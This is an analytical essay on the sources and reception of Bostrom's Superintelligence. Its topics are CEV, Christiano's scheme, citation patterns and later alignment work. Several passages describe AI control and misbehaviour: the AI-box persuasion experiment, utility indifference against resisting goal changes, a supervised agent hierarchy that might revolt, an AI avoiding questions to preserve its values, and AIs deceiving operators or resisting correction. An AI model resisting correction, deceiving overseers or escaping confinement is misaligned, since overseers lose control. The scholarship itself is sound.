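Bostrom's main alternative is an AI that does whatever is morally right and works out for itself what that is (p. 217). Its designers would not have to decide whose wishes count or how much agreement is enough. The AI would also act well even if humanity's considered wishes turned out to be terrible, which Bostrom regards as a real possibility. Both "morally right" and "more the people we wished we were" are hard to define, and he thinks programmers are nowhere near being able to express either in code (p. 218).

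This goal presupposes moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. In the survey Bostrom cites, 56.4 per cent of philosophers leaned towards realism and 27.7 per cent against it. He suggests that if the AI found no suitable moral truths, it could switch to CEV or shut itself down.

Bostrom's more serious worry is that doing what is morally right may be very bad for us. If an action is right only if it produces the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering, the AI might turn everything within reach into machinery for producing pleasure. Human brains produce pleasure inefficiently, so everyone would probably die (p. 219).

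Bostrom tries to make the goal less demanding by having the AI choose, from the morally permissible actions, the one that humanity's CEV would prefer. This helps if morality only forbids certain things. If morality requires the best outcome, only the best action is permissible and people's wishes make no difference. He also considers having the AI do whatever we would have had most reason to ask it to do (p. 220). Some philosophers think that people always have most reason to do what is morally best. If they are right, this goal is just as dangerous. The table compares the goals, assuming that the AI knows which moral view is correct.

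| Goal | If the only right action is to maximize pleasure | If there are no moral truths |
|---|---|---|
| CEV | Follows the wishes on which people would agree | Follows the wishes on which people would agree |
| Do what is right | Probably kills everyone | Switches to CEV or shuts down |
| Do what is permissible | Probably kills everyone | Shuts down |
| Do what we have most reason to ask | Probably kills everyone, if moral reasons always win | Depends on what other reasons people have |

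Bostrom would prefer a compromise in which the AI devotes a hundred billion galaxies to pleasure and leaves the Milky Way to us. He says this is consistent with giving morality great weight (pp. 219–220). Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 24* (2015), a post for the LessWrong reading group on the book, quotes an objection by the mathematician Olle Häggström. He argues that what happens in the other galaxies is the same either way, so the decision should depend only on the Milky Way. In his view, keeping it for ourselves might mean that 10^24 beings thrive there instead of 10^45 even happier ones, which would make it by far the most immoral act anyone on Earth had ever committed.

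Häggström is right by the standard of the moral theory in the example, which counts total pleasure, not the share of the universe devoted to it. Bostrom's position is easier to defend as a choice by people who care about morality but also about other things. Bostrom also argues, on practical grounds that the objection does not address, that if nobody would agree to build the morally perfect machine, promoting one that is nearly as good might do more good.

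The last alternative is to tell the AI to be nice, or to do what its designers mean. Bostrom points out that "nice" can also mean polite or fussy, so the instruction works only if the AI already interprets it as intended (pp. 220–221). The proposal therefore depends on the instruction "Do What I Mean". To explain that instruction, he considers what people would choose if they had more time, knowledge and intelligence, which brings him back to CEV.

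Grace doubts that a person making a vague request always has something specific in mind. More often, she thinks, they would settle on something after further thought, so an AI told to do what they meant would have to investigate their values in general. She also quotes the critic Alexander Kruel, who thinks this kind of failure unlikely. He argues that a machine clever enough to outsmart humanity must already do what its designers intended in countless ways, just as an autopilot that never crashes is unlikely to keep choosing the wrong airport. Grace disagrees, and Bostrom points out in his discussion of value learning that an AI could understand exactly what people meant and still not be motivated to do it (p. 196).

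### Who had these ideas first?

Some of these alternatives are older than the book. Bostrom goes further in the body of his 2003 paper than in its abstract. He suggests asking a superintelligence how we would judge possible outcomes if we had thought about them for a very long time, with better memory and intelligence, and having it work out the real intention behind a request. These early forms of extrapolation and "Do What I Mean" appeared a year before Yudkowsky's document. But Bostrom was describing questions to put to a superintelligence that was already friendly. Yudkowsky made the answer to such a question the AI's goal, which is a good reason for Bostrom to treat CEV as the prototype.

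"Do What I Mean" also has a forerunner on a blog. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky (2007) describes a genie to whom one can safely say "I wish for you to do what I should wish for", which is very close to Bostrom's goal of doing what we would have had most reason to ask. Bostrom does not cite the post in his notes to these pages. He traces the phrase "Do What I Mean" to software design, citing a work from 1966 (p. 298). Yudkowsky had already proposed in 2001, in his causal validity semantics, that an AI should follow what its programmers were trying to say.

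Bostrom's proposal for an AI that does what is right resembles a view that Yudkowsky had held and abandoned. Yudkowsky recalls in the 2004 document that at sixteen he thought he only had to build a powerful self-improving machine and "wave it cheerily on its way". Bostrom's version avoids the objection that Bostrom himself had raised to that view in 1998, because it makes morality the machine's goal instead of relying on intelligence to produce it. The combination of moral permissibility with CEV and the Milky Way compromise both seem to be Bostrom's own ideas, and he cites nobody for either. However, the instruction to shut down when the goal makes no sense is similar to a safeguard in Yudkowsky's document.

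### Why CEV got more space than Christiano's scheme

The section on CEV takes up about six pages, and Bostrom keeps returning to it in the next four. Christiano's scheme gets little more than a page in Box 12.

The proposals' ages probably explain part of the difference. When the book came out, people had been discussing CEV for a decade, and Muehlhauser and Helm had written about it for an academic volume, whereas Christiano's post was only two years old. CEV is also easier to explain to someone who knows no computer science. Bostrom's division of the subject mattered too, since it put Christiano's scheme in chapter 12. Precision does not explain the difference, since Christiano's proposal is close to mathematics, while Bostrom calls his own outline of CEV "the merest schematic" (p. 216).

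There may also have been a political reason. Christiano's scheme allows for moral growth, because the modelled person can change her mind. But whoever chose her would have enormous influence, and rival groups would have a strong motive to fight over the choice. CEV does better on both counts, although Bostrom never makes the comparison. In a note to chapter 14 that does not mention Christiano, he asks how much would be lost if one random person's desires shaped the future instead of everybody's, and says the answer might depend on whether those desires were idealized (p. 301).

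Bostrom left out a fallback in Yudkowsky's document that links the two proposals. If CEV failed, Yudkowsky was willing to try extrapolating a single "idealized generic human" instead. Had the chapter included this fallback, Christiano's scheme would have looked like a more exact version of an idea Yudkowsky had already considered, though with a particular person in place of a generic one.

Readers could take the extra space as a recommendation. Häggström (2014) wrote on his blog that September that CEV was the method Bostrom seemed "most inclined to tentatively endorse". Bostrom does not say this outright. On page 220 he is still asking whether to choose CEV, one of the moral goals or something else. When he tries to leave that decision to the AI, he ends up with CEV again.

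## Other blog ideas in the book, and how it gives credit

The bibliography of *Superintelligence* (pages 305 to 324) has 469 entries. Bostrom labels twelve of them, or 2.6 per cent, "(blog)", including Christiano's post. The list gives little sign of how much of the discussion had taken place on forums and personal sites.

### The twelve entries

This count follows Bostrom's own label, so it includes two comments and a wiki page. It excludes web pages and manuscripts that he describes in other ways, including eight documents that MIRI issued itself. It also excludes a page on Yudkowsky's website about the AI-box experiment. In that experiment, one person played an AI and had two hours to persuade another, by text alone, to let it out. The "AI" succeeded in three of five cases (p. 283).

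Five of the twelve come from LessWrong: posts by Wei Dai, Alexander Kruel and Yudkowsky, and comments by Holden Karnofsky and David Dalrymple. A sixth, the wiki page Kruel compiled, is on LessWrong's wiki. Two posts, by Bostrom and Hanson, come from Overcoming Bias. The other four come from Christiano's Ordinary Ideas, Jeff Kaufman's personal blog, Paul Gilster's space blog Centauri Dreams, and Philolog, a Stanford blog where Patrick Hunt wrote about silk smuggling.

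| Entry | Where Bostrom cites it | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2009 | Ch. 13, notes 24, 36 and 38 | A proposal about moral uncertainty |
| Christiano, 2012 | Ch. 12, note 26 | The simulated-deliberation scheme |
| Dai, 2009 | Ch. 13, note 37 | A proposal in decision theory |
| Karnofsky, 2012 | Ch. 10, note 11 | The proposal to build AI as a tool |
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | Ch. 4, note 22 | An example of self-reinforcing progress |
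| Kruel, 2011 | Ch. 1, note 82 | Interviews with about 28 AI experts |
| Kruel, 2012 | Ch. 1, note 80 | One expert's definition of human-level AI |
| Kaufman, 2011 | Ch. 2, note 30 | A history of attempts to emulate a roundworm |
| Dalrymple, 2011 | Ch. 2, note 30 | A forecast that he would emulate the worm in two or three years |
| Gilster, 2012 | Ch. 6, note 19 | The possibility of habitable planets around small stars |
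| Hunt, 2011 | Ch. 5, note 6 | A story about monks smuggling silkworms |
| Hanson, 2009 | Ch. 14, note 29 | A reader's comment below the post |

Only the first four concern a proposal for how an AI should work or make choices. Most of the rest supply facts, and a couple are asides. Bostrom warns in his first endnote that not all the endnotes contain useful information (p. 261), and the one about silkworms may be an example. He cites Hanson's post only for a comment below it and does not name the commenter.

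Yudkowsky had written hundreds of blog posts, but Bostrom cites only one of them. He also cites eight other works that Yudkowsky wrote alone, mostly institute documents and book chapters. On the complexity of human values, for example, Bostrom refers readers to a 2011 paper (p. 290), although Yudkowsky had been explaining the idea in posts since at least 2007. An idea that began on a blog could therefore reach the book without adding to the count of cited blog posts.

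### Bostrom's own post on moral uncertainty

The letters after the years in Bostrom's notes need checking. On page 299 he refers to page 190 of "Bostrom 2009b", but in the bibliography that label belongs to a journal article on pages 443 to 445. "Bostrom 2009a" is the blog post *Moral Uncertainty – Towards a Solution?*, published on Overcoming Bias on 1 January 2009. Two of the three notes that cite it are explicitly about moral uncertainty, so the label is correct in those two.

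The post is about how to act when one is unsure which moral theory is true. Bostrom suggested imagining a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and vote. A small group of delegates can still win on the questions most important to their theory by giving up votes on others.

Bostrom cites the post in the book when he discusses an AI that is supposed to do what is morally right. He writes on page 297 that such an AI should not always follow the most probable theory or always choose the action most likely to be right. Suppose it gives a 60 per cent probability to a theory that slightly favours some action and 40 per cent to one that treats the same action as a terrible crime. If the action scores 1 under the first theory and −100 under the second, its expected score is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 100 = −39.4, although it is probably right. Bostrom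 says that some way of weighing probability against the seriousness of a wrong seems necessary, and refers readers to the post for "some ideas in this direction". He does not describe the parliament in any of the three notes.

The only blog entry Bostrom cites three times is one he wrote himself. This is weak evidence of how he credits other people, but he evidently thought a blog post was fit to cite in a book from a university press.

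### Wei Dai's decision theory

Dai's post, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, introduced updateless decision theory. Participants in the LessWrong discussion of Christiano's scheme hoped this theory would solve some of the scheme's problems. Bostrom cites the post in note 37 to chapter 13, which contains only "E.g." and a list of five works: Price (1991), Joyce (1999), Drescher (2006), Yudkowsky (2010) and Dai (2009). Joyce's and Drescher's works are books from university presses, and Price's is an article in a philosophy journal. Bostrom cites Dai's forum post in the same way as these, but he doesn't explain in the note what Dai proposed or how his theory differs from the others.

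Two notes later, Bostrom adds his own suggestion for making the choice of decision theory less critical (p. 298). If the AI's goal came from CEV, people's idealized selves would know which decision theory the AI used. They could then choose values that made it behave well even if the theory was faulty, just as a second lens can correct the distortion of the first. This would help only if the AI reasoned well enough to work out what those idealized selves wanted.

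Although Bostrom cites Dai's theory, Dai is not among the people he thanks on page ix.

### Karnofsky and tool AI

Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticized the Singularity Institute in a long LessWrong post in May 2012. One of his objections was that its researchers assumed a powerful AI would be an agent, which acts on the world to achieve goals. He thought people could build a tool instead. He compared this to Google Maps, which calculates a good route and displays it but leaves the driver to decide whether to follow it. A tool AI would work out which plan best served some purpose and show it to a person.

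Bostrom opens chapter 10 with this suggestion, which he words as "Just build an AI that is like a tool rather than an agent!" (p. 145). He introduces it with "Some say" and replies that it does not remove every safety concern. He cites Karnofsky only in note 11, by surname and year.

Ordinary software can be dangerous when it controls something powerful. Bostrom gives the example of early-warning systems for nuclear war. In 1979 a computer fault led the American air-defence command to report a full-scale Soviet attack, and the United States began preparing to retaliate before radar data showed there was no attack (p. 286).

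A highly capable tool would raise a further problem, because it would have to search for plans. The user must define what counts as a solution, and a powerful search may find something that fits the definition but isn't what they wanted. One of Bostrom's sources describes a computer search for a circuit that would produce a steady oscillation. The search found a circuit that acted as a radio receiver, picking up a signal from nearby computers.

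Karnofsky's tool AI proposal keeps a person in charge of the final decision, which guards against obvious mistakes but only weakly against plans too complicated for that person to evaluate. Bostrom raises the same difficulty for oracles, AIs that only answer questions. He accepts that the user might notice a bad plan before carrying it out, but says this depends partly on whether people can understand what the oracle tells them. They could build a second system to explain what would happen if they followed the answer, but then they would have to trust the second system (p. 286).

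From this debate, Bostrom's bibliography lists only a comment that Karnofsky wrote on 1 August 2012, below Yudkowsky's reply to Karnofsky's original post. It omits the post and the reply, so a reader who looks up the citation starts at the third step of the argument.

Karnofsky continued to argue with MIRI in private. In October 2013 he met Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser together with Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. In the transcript that MIRI (2014) published, Amodei raises the related case of Google selling a general-purpose vision system that someone builds into a larger AI. Yudkowsky says he would be "basically happy" to use such a part if it learned by a well-understood statistical method and only supplied information about the world. He would be much more nervous about a part that controlled the AI's thinking or chose changes to its code. By then the discussion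 had moved from whole systems to their parts and how much damage a faulty one could do.

### Stuart Armstrong's indifference and low-impact goals

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at FHI, wrote on LessWrong about two ways to make an AI less dangerous without giving it a full set of human values. Bostrom uses both ideas, but he cites an FHI technical report, *Utility Indifference* (2010), rather than any of Armstrong's posts.

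Utility indifference is meant to remove an AI's reason to resist having its goal changed. Suppose an AI expects a score of 100 by its present goal if its programmers leave it alone, and 20 if they replace the goal, so it has a reason to stop them. If the programmers add a correction of 80 points for the case where they replace the goal, the AI expects 100 either way and gains nothing by preventing or causing the change. The correction has to be updated whenever the AI's expectations change, so that the two totals stay equal.

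Indifference also has a drawback. By the same arithmetic, an AI that does not care whether its goal changes has no reason to keep the replacement mechanism working, so it would not protect the off switch if doing so took any effort.

Bostrom mentions indifference in one sentence, in a note on page 291 to his discussion of motivational scaffolding. In that approach, programmers give an AI a simple temporary goal and replace it once the AI can represent a better one. Indifference matters more to this plan than the brief mention suggests, because it would remove the AI's incentive to resist the replacement.

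The other idea is to limit how much an AI changes the world. On page 141 Bostrom imagines an oracle that aims to answer correctly while having as little effect as possible, apart from the effects of giving people true answers. He cites the same technical report, although only indifference is in its title. He says the hard part is defining "impact" so that the AI counts the same changes as large that we do. An AI might also discover that the concepts in its definition rest on a mistake about physics, as scientists discovered about phlogiston. The programmers would then want it to carry the spirit of its goal over into the new theory (p. 146).

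Chapter 10 covers oracles at length, but its notes do not cite Armstrong. Bostrom proposes giving an oracle the goal of answering a single question and then stopping, so that it has no reason to manipulate people into asking easier ones. He also suggests running several oracles with slightly different code and comparing their answers. He names no source for either idea, but that does not show that he took them from anyone.

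An omission in the same chapter shows how little one can infer from a missing citation. The *AI risk bibliography (draft)* includes "Thinking inside the box: Using and controlling an Oracle AI", a forthcoming journal article by Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom. The book's bibliography omits it, although Bostrom knew about the article and had no motive to hide a debt to his own work.

### Where institution design came from

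One technique in chapter 12, institution design, is to build a superintelligence out of many smaller agents arranged to check each other. Suppose the agents start as brain emulations with decent motives, and their owners want to make them more intelligent without corrupting them. Bostrom suggests enhancing a few first and having a panel of unenhanced agents examine the results. The rest receive the enhancement only if the panel is satisfied (p. 203).

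He then extends this to a permanent hierarchy in which less intelligent agents supervise more intelligent ones. A supervisor can watch everything its subordinates do, test them with simulated temptations, pause them, or restore them to an earlier state. Each level has half as many agents as the one below it, so a thousand workers need 500 police agents, 250 special-police agents, 125 agents on the next level, and so on, for a total approaching a thousand supervisors. If every agent needs the same computing power, supervision at most doubles the computing power required (pp. 204–205). A few humans would control the top level.

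Bostrom admits that this sounds like "a rather horrible North Korean labor camp" (p. 205) and suggests using volunteers who may leave at any time. He is also unsure whether the arrangement would be stable. A supervisor may need to watch the agents two levels down to check that those one level down are doing their jobs, and he leaves open how far this monitoring would have to extend (p. 294). Superintelligent agents might also coordinate a revolt without communicating, by predicting what the others would do.

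Bostrom names possible forerunners of the hierarchy only in note 32: "Cf. Armstrong (2007) and Shulman (2010b)". Armstrong's *Chaining God*, an unpublished manuscript he had put on a website, describes a chain of AIs that connects human beings to a vastly superior intelligence, with each link responsible for the trustworthiness of the next. Carl Shulman's work is a Singularity Institute document about groups of copied brain emulations that act together. "Cf." only means "compare", so the note doesn't establish whether Bostrom got the hierarchy from either of them. He cites no blog post for this section, so institution design does not belong among the ideas that demonstrably came from blogs.

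Shulman also wrote a 2012 conference paper on whether untrustworthy brain emulations could help to make trustworthy ones. Its title seems closer to the subject, but Bostrom cites it in chapter 11, when discussing the dangers biological humans would face if digital societies changed very quickly (p. 287), and not in the notes on institution design.

### From a name in the text to no credit at all

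Bostrom gives the most visible credit by naming people in the main text, where even readers who never turn to the back of the book will see it. He names Yudkowsky for CEV and for the two older ideas in Box 11, external reference semantics and causal validity semantics. He names Christiano in Box 12 and again in the table that closes the chapter.

Bostrom names Dai, Karnofsky and Armstrong in notes to the chapters that use their ideas, but doesn't describe what they contributed. He gives fuller credit in the note to Dewey's formula, which lists other people whose work lies behind the theory of value learning. They include Marcus Hutter, Shane Legg and Nick Hay, each with a year, and Moshe Looks and Peter de Blanc, with no work cited (p. 291).

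Some credits are for conversations. In the notes on controlling an AI through rewards, Bostrom writes, "I owe this idea to Carl Shulman" (page 283). The idea is to reward the AI with secret digital tokens that it values and its keepers hand out. The AI must want the tokens themselves, because if it only wanted to believe it had them, it could deceive itself. The keepers also need a cipher that a superintelligence cannot break, and Bostrom warns that the AI might recover the secret from traces in somebody's brain or in the device that generated the random numbers. He cites no blog post or other publication by Shulman for this idea.

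Bostrom credits Shulman personally three more times: for the term "technology coupling" (p. 300), for helping, along with Armstrong, with a mathematical model of rival AI projects (p. 302), and for stressing that a good project would abandon years of work if it learned that its design was unsafe (p. 304). Nobody else gets as many personal credits. Rebecca Roache and the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler each get one for something they told Bostrom privately.

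In a note to chapter 1, Bostrom says that the statistician I. J. Good partly foreshadowed the general idea of indirect normativity in a 1982 article, "Ethical Machines" (p. 262). The article appeared nineteen years before *Creating Friendly AI* and thirty before Christiano's post. The note is easy to miss because it is mainly about early warnings of danger from AI and belongs to a passage about two hundred pages before the chapter on indirect normativity.

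On page ix, Bostrom thanks sixty people for discussions that clarified his thinking, including Christiano, Armstrong, Shulman and Yudkowsky. The list is alphabetical and doesn't show who contributed what. He adds that he has tried to be "somewhat diligent" about citations, but that the influences are "too many to fully document".

### Proposals that did not get in

Looking only at ideas that reached the book would overstate the blogs' influence. The *AI risk bibliography (draft)* includes two proposals from 2009 and 2010 that were freely available online but that Bostrom does not cite.

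Ben Goertzel proposed "coherent aggregated volition" in a blog post in March 2010. It would combine the values people already have into a consistent and reasonably compact set that stays as close as possible to everyone's. Goertzel wanted to avoid predicting what people would want if they were wiser. His proposal would have made a natural comparison with CEV in chapter 13. Bostrom knew of Goertzel, because he cites a survey of expert opinion that Goertzel co-wrote.

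The other is Tim Freeman's *Using compassion and respect to motivate an artificial intelligence*, a manuscript he posted on his own website in March 2009. Freeman described an AI that infers what people want from their behaviour and tries to provide it, while taking special care not to leave anyone worse off. This was an early example of value learning, two years before Dewey's paper, but Bostrom does not list Freeman among the forerunners on page 291.

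The book discusses the idea of reducing an AI's impact but does not cite Armstrong's LessWrong posts about it, so this omission is only partial. It is unclear from any of these cases why something was left out. Bostrom may not have read Freeman's manuscript, or he may have read it and thought other work more useful.

### Contact or place of publication?

Freeman's manuscript and Armstrong's *Chaining God* were both unpublished, available on websites, and on the 2012 reading list. Bostrom cites Armstrong but not Freeman. He also thanks Armstrong, a colleague at FHI, for discussions and research help, but does not thank Freeman. One pair proves little, but the whole list allows a larger comparison.

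Thirty-two of the 82 entries in the *AI risk bibliography (draft)* are also in the book's bibliography, counting three works that Bostrom lists in a different version. The table divides all 82 entries first by whether he was an author or thanks an author on page ix, then by where the work was available. "Only on a website" covers institute documents, manuscripts, personal web pages and Goertzel's blog post.

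| Works on the 2012 list | Number | Also in the book's bibliography | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom was an author | 7 | 6 | 86% |
| Bostrom thanks at least one author | 30 | 16 | 53% |
| Bostrom thanks none of the authors | 45 | 10 | 22% |
| Available only on a website | 17 | 7 | 41% |
| Published in some other way | 65 | 25 | 38% |

A work that existed only on a website was about as likely to reach the bibliography as one in a journal, book or conference volume. Personal contact with Bostrom mattered much more. Even excluding Bostrom's own works, those by people he thanks were more than twice as likely to be included as the others.

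This does not prove that contact caused the citations, since Bostrom may have sought people out because he had already read their work and found it useful. Some writers on the list could not have talked to him, such as Samuel Butler, who wrote about the evolution of machines in 1863. The list has only one blog post and no LessWrong posts, so we cannot use it to judge how blog posts fared. It also reflects what one compiler in the core network thought worth reading.

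Contact with the wider network also did not always mean contact with Bostrom. At the October 2013 meeting with Karnofsky, Muehlhauser said he was starting a reading group for a nearly complete draft of *Superintelligence*. According to the MIRI transcript, some participants in the institute's research workshops were going to join. Christiano had attended one of those workshops in November 2012 and was still developing the mathematics that came out of it. He had also spent time at FHI. Karnofsky knew the people at MIRI well enough to criticize their strategy in person, but Bostrom does not thank him in the book.

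There are exceptions in both directions. Bostrom thanks the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who had three works on the 2012 list, including a journal article on how to confine a dangerous AI. None of the three is in the book's bibliography, although chapter 9 discusses confinement at length. Bostrom did cite Dai, who had no journal article on the list and is not in the acknowledgments.

Contact with Bostrom may have affected how prominently an idea appeared more than whether it appeared at all. Of the ten other people whose blog entries are in the bibliography, he thanks only Christiano, Hanson and Yudkowsky. The other seven are cited without any recorded contact, mostly because their entries supplied a useful fact. But among the three outsiders whose blog entries contained a proposal, only Christiano is thanked on page ix, and only his proposal appears with its author's name in the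 main text.

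## Did the book make these ideas canonical? 2014–2026

An idea is canonical if researchers cite one work as its standard statement, put that work on reading lists and start from it when they propose something new. *Superintelligence* could have made some of its ideas canonical and not others. Some of its readers, the members of the core network, had read Christiano's post and Yudkowsky's 2004 document before the book came out, so their later citations show which version they preferred. Others came to the subject through the book and usually knew only its version, so their citations mostly show what they noticed in it.

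By this test, the book did much more to establish the general ideas than Christiano's scheme. Within months, even Yudkowsky's own institute was citing it for the idea behind CEV. Researchers interested in simulated deliberation generally went to Christiano's own writing instead, and he was already working on a replacement for the scheme.

### The reading group

MIRI's reading group started on LessWrong on 15 September 2014, with 29 weekly posts scheduled. In each post, Katja Grace summarized about half a chapter, added notes, and invited readers to discuss it in the comments. The group spent one week on CEV alone. It covered Christiano's scheme at the beginning of February 2015, in the same week as the rest of the section on value learning.

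In her notes for that week, Grace recommended Dewey's 2011 paper as the main work on value learning in AI safety. For readers who had just met Christiano's name in Box 12, she recommended a newer proposal of his, approval-directed agents, which she described as an alternative to loading values into an AI at all.

Some of them discussed the newer proposal. One wanted the AI to seek the approval of a large part of humanity through mobile phones, asking people to judge decisions without knowing whether they personally would win or lose. Another replied that the answers would depend on how the AI worded its questions, and that many people would vote on things they did not understand.

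Others discussed the Hail Mary approach. One reader asked why it mattered whether alien superintelligences existed, since the AI only imagines what they would want. The reply was Bostrom's own point that the approach fails if every civilization relies on it. Another participant worried that modelling alien civilizations accurately might mean creating conscious minds, and preferred to have the AI work out what a slightly different humanity would have built, one that took the danger seriously and waited a few hundred years. This proposal resembles simulated deliberation, with a civilization in place of one person, but nobody in the discussion connected it with Box 12.

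The longest argument was about value learning. Grace described an owner who shouts "friendly" at some of an AI's actions. A reinforcement learner tries to hear the word as often as possible, whereas a value learner treats it as evidence about something else and gains nothing by tricking the owner into shouting it. A sceptic replied that the shouts are what create the positive examples, so a machine could just as reasonably learn to make the owner shout. Grace answered that a shout makes an action an example but doesn't make it friendly. Both started from Bostrom's distinction, though they disagreed about whether it was real.

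### What alignment researchers cited the book for

MIRI's research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), is the best evidence of how the core network used the book. It describes the mathematical problems that the institute wanted to solve before anyone built a machine more intelligent than people. It cites the book for the definition of superintelligence, for an AI's incentives to deceive its operators, and for the difficulty of restricting what an AI can do. It also cites chapter 12 for the need for value learning, but does not cite Dewey.

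Near the end of the agenda, MIRI's researchers ask how an AI should handle moral questions that its operators cannot answer. They credit chapter 13 with suggesting that the AI work out what the operators would conclude if they had more information and more time to think. This is the central idea of CEV, which Yudkowsky had published through the same institute ten years earlier. The agenda lists several of his later works but not the 2004 document. The book had replaced it as the work to cite, at least in a paper meant for outsiders. MIRI had good reason to prefer a university press book to a web document that its author had called obsolete, so the choice is weak evidence of who its researchers thought had the idea first.

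Soares and Fallenstein, however, went back to a blog for a method. They write that Christiano had sketched one way to extrapolate a person's volition, and cite "Specifying 'enlightened judgment' precisely (reprise)", which he published on Ordinary Ideas on 27 August 2014, a few days before the book's American release. They cite neither his 2012 post nor Bostrom's retelling of it. Readers of Ordinary Ideas had little use for Bostrom's one-page summary, because Christiano was still revising the proposal there.

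*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong 2015), a paper from FHI, cites the book for the harm that badly chosen values could do, and Dewey for the idea that an AI could learn its values. But its main formula is the one in Box 10, including the separate statement that a utility function is the "correct" one, which Dewey's version lacks. Armstrong gives no source for the formula, so a count of citations would miss this connection. He and Bostrom were colleagues, and the formula could have passed between them in either direction before the book appeared.

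Armstrong had found a fault in the formula. Suppose an AI thinks the right utility function is equally likely to count cakes or deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask people about its values first. It has already worked out that they would say "cakes". If it asks, it will care only about cakes, bake one, and score 1. If it does not ask, it will remain undecided and cause three deaths, for an expected score of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it avoids asking. If it could instead bake three cakes or cause one death, it would give something up for the chance to ask.

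The AI can do this because whether it asks affects which values count as correct. Armstrong's remedy requires that no action change the probability the AI expects, on average, to assign to each utility function. Under this rule, an AI that knows it would be told "cakes" must already value cakes.

This rule is still not quite enough. Suppose the AI does not know whether cakes or deaths will be easier to produce, and expects to be told that the right value is whichever is harder. On average the answer favours neither value, so it satisfies the rule, but the AI would still rather not hear it. Armstrong therefore requires the rule to hold given any particular fact, such as that cakes are easy. He bases this requirement on a principle about evidence. In a footnote, he credits the LessWrong post "Conservation of Expected Evidence" as the first he knew of to write up the principle in those terms.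 FHI researchers were still taking ideas directly from LessWrong after the book came out.

### The Hail Mary approach after the book

Bostrom soon returned to one of the two ideas in Box 12, the Hail Mary approach, in a December 2014 paper. He cites the book, Yudkowsky's 2004 document and Dewey's paper for indirect normativity, but Christiano appears in neither the references nor the acknowledgments. Bostrom still presents the Hail Mary as a fallback, this time explicitly for CEV, and does not mention that the book had offered Christiano's scheme as another shortcut.

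The new version relies on acausal trade, a bargain between parties who cannot communicate, in which each works out what the other would do and acts accordingly. People would give their AI an extra desire that alien superintelligences could satisfy using very few resources. For example, the AI might want each of them to create a "cookie", such as a particular one-megabyte data file. Aliens who wanted some influence over our AI would create the file, and our AI would give their wishes some weight in return. Bostrom calls this kind of desire porous because, like a sponge, it fills a large space but leaves room for other things.

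Let *U*₁ be the AI's main goal and *U*₂ the fraction of alien superintelligences that create the file. As long as *U*₁ is positive, the AI maximizes, apart from a tiny extra term:

*U*₁ × (1 + γ*U*₂)

γ sets how much the AI cares about the files. If γ is 0.1, persuading another 1 per cent of the aliens to create one raises the total by about 0.1 per cent. Bostrom imagines that the main goal has gone wrong and is now to turn 10^11 galaxies into paperclips. The AI would then give up about 0.1 per cent of them, or 10^8 galaxies, for this increase. Suppose the aliens capture only 1 per cent of these, only 1 per cent of the aliens have any values friendly to humans, and those values have only 1 per cent of the influence among that group. People would still get a hundred galaxies. Bostrom says a thousand because he has the AI give up 10^9 galaxies, ten times what his formula implies. The mistake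 does not affect his argument that a very small share would be enough for us.

The file has to be easy for programmers to specify and for a superintelligence to guess, but hard for a civilization like ours to find. Bostrom explains why human DNA would not work as a file that only aliens with similar origins would recognize. In a small universe nobody else would have our DNA, and a universe large enough for somebody else to have it would also contain so many civilizations using the same trick that almost any DNA sequence would be somebody's cookie. Aliens could then find trading partners by making sequences at random, so the DNA would not select the ones who resembled us.

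Grace mentioned the paper in the reading group's notes. The paper shows that Box 12 led to new technical work, but because its author was developing his own idea, it is weak evidence that anyone else adopted that idea.

### What the reviewers noticed

In his *Futures* review, *Taking superintelligence seriously*, Brundage (2015) called the book by far the best work on the subject. He did not mention Box 12, Christiano or CEV. He said only that none of Bostrom's better solutions, which he did not name, was detailed enough to implement soon.

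Brundage describes the earlier literature as mostly conference papers, edited volumes and journalistic books, leaving out blogs and institute documents. He was evidently willing to treat a blog post as a serious source, since he cites two on how quickly an AI could improve, one by Robin Hanson and one that Grace wrote for the reading group. But readers of his review would not learn that some of the book's proposals came from blog posts.

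Ben Goertzel knew the older writing well and had helped Bostrom organize a conference at Oxford in 2012. In his long review, *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (2015), he argues that Yudkowsky had already stated every big idea in the book. But the ideas he lists are about danger: machines could improve themselves, their goals would probably drift away from ours, and they might then destroy us. He does not mention CEV, which would have strongly supported his claim, or Christiano's scheme, which would have been an exception to it. He also does not mention his own rival to CEV, coherent aggregated volition, which Bostrom had left out of the book.

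Goertzel would put the book on a reading list of five to ten works about the future of AI, but would never give it to a newcomer alone. He also credits it with helping persuade Elon Musk to give $10 million for research on making AI beneficial, of which FHI and MIRI received the two largest shares. For both reviewers, then, *Superintelligence* was a standard statement of why advanced AI might be dangerous, but its proposals for choosing an AI's goal made little impression on them.

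### Approval-directed agents

The proposal that Grace recommended is in Christiano's *Approval directed agents*, which he also put on Arbital. Before acting, an AI called Arthur estimates how highly a person called Hugh would rate each possible action if he thought about it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh does not actually have to rate anything, so one Hugh can supervise many Arthurs.

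Hugh only has to judge the next action, whereas the person modelled in the 2012 proposal had to define a goal for the whole future. This makes the AI, Arthur, less capable in one respect, because he will not make a brilliant chess move that Hugh would consider a blunder. To get round this, Christiano suggests imagining a Hugh with more time, powerful computers and many assistants, or having Hugh rate the small steps in Arthur's reasoning instead of the final move. Arthur could also help design a better supervisor for his successor.

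The ratings need some care. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing under him, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so Arthur crosses. If Hugh instead rates an unnecessary detour 0.995, since it does little harm, the detour's expected rating is just over 0.995 and Arthur takes it.

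Christiano thought this design would fail more gently than one with a goal. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur will work carelessly, and somebody will notice. But an AI with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the mistake and resist correction.

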